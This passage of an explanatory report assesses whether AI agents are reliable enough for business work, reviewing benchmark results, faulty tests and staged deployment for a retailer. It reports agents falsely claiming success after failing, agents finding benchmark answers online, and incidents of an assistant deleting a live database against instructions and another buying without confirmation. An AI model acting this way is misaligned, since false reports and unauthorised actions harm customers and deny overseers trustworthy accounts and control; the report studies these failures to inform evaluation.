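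The original 9.9% does not estimate how often agents fail at ordinary work. Shepard and Salimans started from workflows that users of Zapier's own agents had complained about, and made tasks harder when models solved them too easily. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%, compared with 1.5% on the benchmark.

The agents also usually reported success when they had failed, which is more worrying for a business. They did so in 72% of Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Since Opus failed about 90% of the tasks, roughly 65% of all its runs ended with a false report of success. A reported failure takes some staff time to handle, but a false report of success can leave the problem undiscovered until a customer complains.

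The same tasks also give very different headline figures depending on the scoring. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) explains that its version gives partial credit for objectives completed without breaking business rules. The leading results in late November, from Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page and Zapier's leaderboard, were:

| What the score counts | Best result |
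|---|---|
| Objectives completed, even if the agent broke a rule | 94% |
| Objectives completed without breaking a rule | 79% |
| Tasks in which every check passed | 56% |

Breaking few rules is not enough either. Gemma 3 12B and other small models were among those with the fewest violations, at 0.00 per task, presumably because they changed very little.

Progress has been slower on *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a test by the software company ServiceNow that gives agents 1,150 tasks in areas such as customer service and human resources. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a success rate of 37.4%. The researchers also tested agents on 30 impossible tasks, and the best model declined only 53.9% of them without causing side effects. They concluded that agents were "not yet ready for autonomous enterprise deployment".

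Step-by-step plans written by human experts raised success rates by 14 to 35 percentage points. This supports preparing agents before deployment, although a company can't normally provide a plan for each task. A retailer with a written procedure for returns still couldn't write a new plan for every customer.

By July, Claude Fable 5 had scored 51% on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026). The model passed 79% of the individual checks, but a task scores zero if any check fails. In early December, the *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* page still listed 51.1% as the highest score, although Artificial Analysis had by then run newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

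The newest test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), is the closest to the retailer's situation. The paper, written by Salesforce employees, tested sixteen systems on 555 simulated conversations in nine fields. Overall success ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first. Customer support was the hardest field, with an average of 56.4%. In retail, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 87 of 95 tasks. The agents had instructions and tools prepared for each kind of request, so these weren't raw deployments. The test did not include the leading models of late 2026.

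In one run, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply was acceptable, and it had used the right tools in the right order. Only a check of the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155, revealed the second charge. In about a tenth of the runs with a graded reply, the reply passed but another check failed.

Agents often failed tasks by leaving them unfinished rather than by doing something forbidden. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, they respected all of them in 91.2% of runs but met every requirement in only 66.8%. The 8.8% of runs that broke a prohibition matter more to a decision about safety than the overall failure rate, but that figure counts a harmless attempt that the software rejected the same as a change to the wrong customer's account.

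Running costs also affect the threshold. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 3 cents per task in this test, which is close to negligible, but the top system on Zapier's leaderboard cost $1.69. At that price, if each error loses $50 and staff never make errors, the highest acceptable error rate falls from 10% to 6.6%.

### Faults in the tests

Some apparent failures by agents are mistakes in the test. According to Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, an older customer-service benchmark, have known faults in their grading or instructions. The faults described on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page include wrong passenger details, ambiguous requests and flights on dates that have already passed. Some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel.

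An agent that got all 26 sound tasks right and failed every faulty one would score 52%. An agent with a higher score must have passed some faulty tasks. Where a faulty task requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. The best accuracy in Princeton's lists is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the sound tasks, though the lists may not cover the same agents.

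Faults like these would distort a company's choice of agent, and they can make agents look better or worse than they are. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples of both kinds of error. Some agents found a benchmark's answers online, which inflated their scores. A scoring bug in another test lowered a model's result by 16%. In the airline tasks, faulty and ambiguous instructions led the benchmark to understate the agents' success over five repeated attempts by nearly 50%.

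Kirgis and colleagues propose reading the logs. A log can show whether an agent that failed a refund task paid $5 too little or twice the correct amount, while a pass-or-fail score would be the same in both cases.

Some of the low scores may still be right, but a company should check a sample of both the failures and the successes before it decides whether an agent can do the work.

### What real deployments have reported

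Most figures from real deployments come from companies with something to sell. The 70% resolution rate at an accounting firm doesn't count wrong answers. Salesforce also reports that its platform raised subscriber retention at the media company Grupo Globo by 22%, but it gives no comparison group. Neither figure can therefore go into the threshold formula.

Klarna, a payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive said that concentrating on cost had lowered quality. Both accounts come from the company, but the second is more informative because it was awkward to admit.

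Incident reports, unlike resolution rates, describe failures without counting the tasks that went well. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These cases show that agents can cause serious harm in use, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them alone.

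A retailer could get better evidence from its own traffic by randomly sending some conversations to the agent and others to staff. It could then compare how many customers write again about the same problem, how many refunds need correcting and how many people complain. Random assignment matters because an agent that receives only the easy questions will look better than the staff who handle the rest.

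### Releasing an agent in stages

The retailer can deploy the agent in stages, starting where errors do no harm and giving it more freedom as the evidence improves.

In the first stage, the retailer tests the agent on past requests in a copy of its own systems. It should choose the requests at random and test rare but costly cases separately. Rewording the requests would show whether the agent handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan", an example from Rabanser and colleagues. The retailer should check the order records as well as the replies, because the double charge in *CRM-Agent-Bench* did not appear in the conversation.

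The acceptable error rate determines how many requests it needs. If the agent makes no errors in n independent tests, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below e when

(1 − e)ⁿ < 0.05

To support a claim that an agent's error rate is below 10%, a business needs 29 tests without an error, or 46 with one error. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 tests without an error. A small shop can therefore test an agent for low-stakes questions in a day or two, while a lender that loses $5,000 per error needs thousands of cases with known correct answers.

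In the second stage, the agent drafts replies and staff decide whether to send them. This lets the retailer measure the agent on current requests while a person remains responsible, as Amazon did with its support drafts. The retailer can also see which drafts need review.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make that choice. The company sets a reliability target, finds the rule that meets it with the least human review, and then tests that rule on new cases. The researchers, at Scale AI, tried this with 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital patients' records. On its own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. Reaching a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can therefore need quite different amounts of staff time,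 because one gives better signals about which of its answers are doubtful.

Those confidence signals can be poor. On Princeton's sound airline tasks, the chance that an agent was more confident in a success than in a failure ranged from 42% to 75%, and guessing would give 50%. The retailer should test any rule based on confidence before using it to skip review of drafts the agent is confident in.

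The third stage is limited traffic, in which the agent answers some customers directly, on one type of request and with a low refund limit. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and each error costs $50, its errors would cost $5,000 on 1% of 100,000 conversations, compared with $500,000 on all of them.

After that, the retailer has to keep checking, because policies, products and models change. Complaints reveal only the errors that customers notice, so staff should also audit a random sample of conversations. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful precaution from a commercial system that learns procedures from agents' past work. The system stores the outcome an agent reports separately from any verification by a person or other software, and an agent can't label its own report as independently verified. The retailer could keep refund records the same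 way. It could also rerun its first-stage tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a policy page. It should decide in advance what error rate would make it withdraw the agent.

### Whether a lightly prepared model could pass

A general model with a short instruction and no company documents could probably handle questions that have nothing to do with the company, such as how to pair Bluetooth headphones with a phone. But customers will also ask about opening hours or returns, and the model will have to abstain or guess.

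A small shop could change this considerably with a little preparation. It could put its ten help pages in the prompt, tell the agent to pass everything else to staff, and give it no power to issue refunds. Haiku's 97% on Zapier's simple tasks suggests that even a small model can be reliable when the instructions are explicit and the work is easy. A 3% error rate would be well within the 10% limit for a $50 loss. But those were simulated office tasks, so the shop would still need to test the agent on its own 29 questions, including the one about the headphones.

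The evidence for letting the same agent issue refunds is weaker. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 8 of the 95 retail tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, or 8.4%, even with prepared instructions and tools. If those tasks were a random sample of the shop's requests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%. The cost of each failure could range from nothing to far more than $50, so the shop would have to estimate these costs before it knew which side of the threshold it was on.
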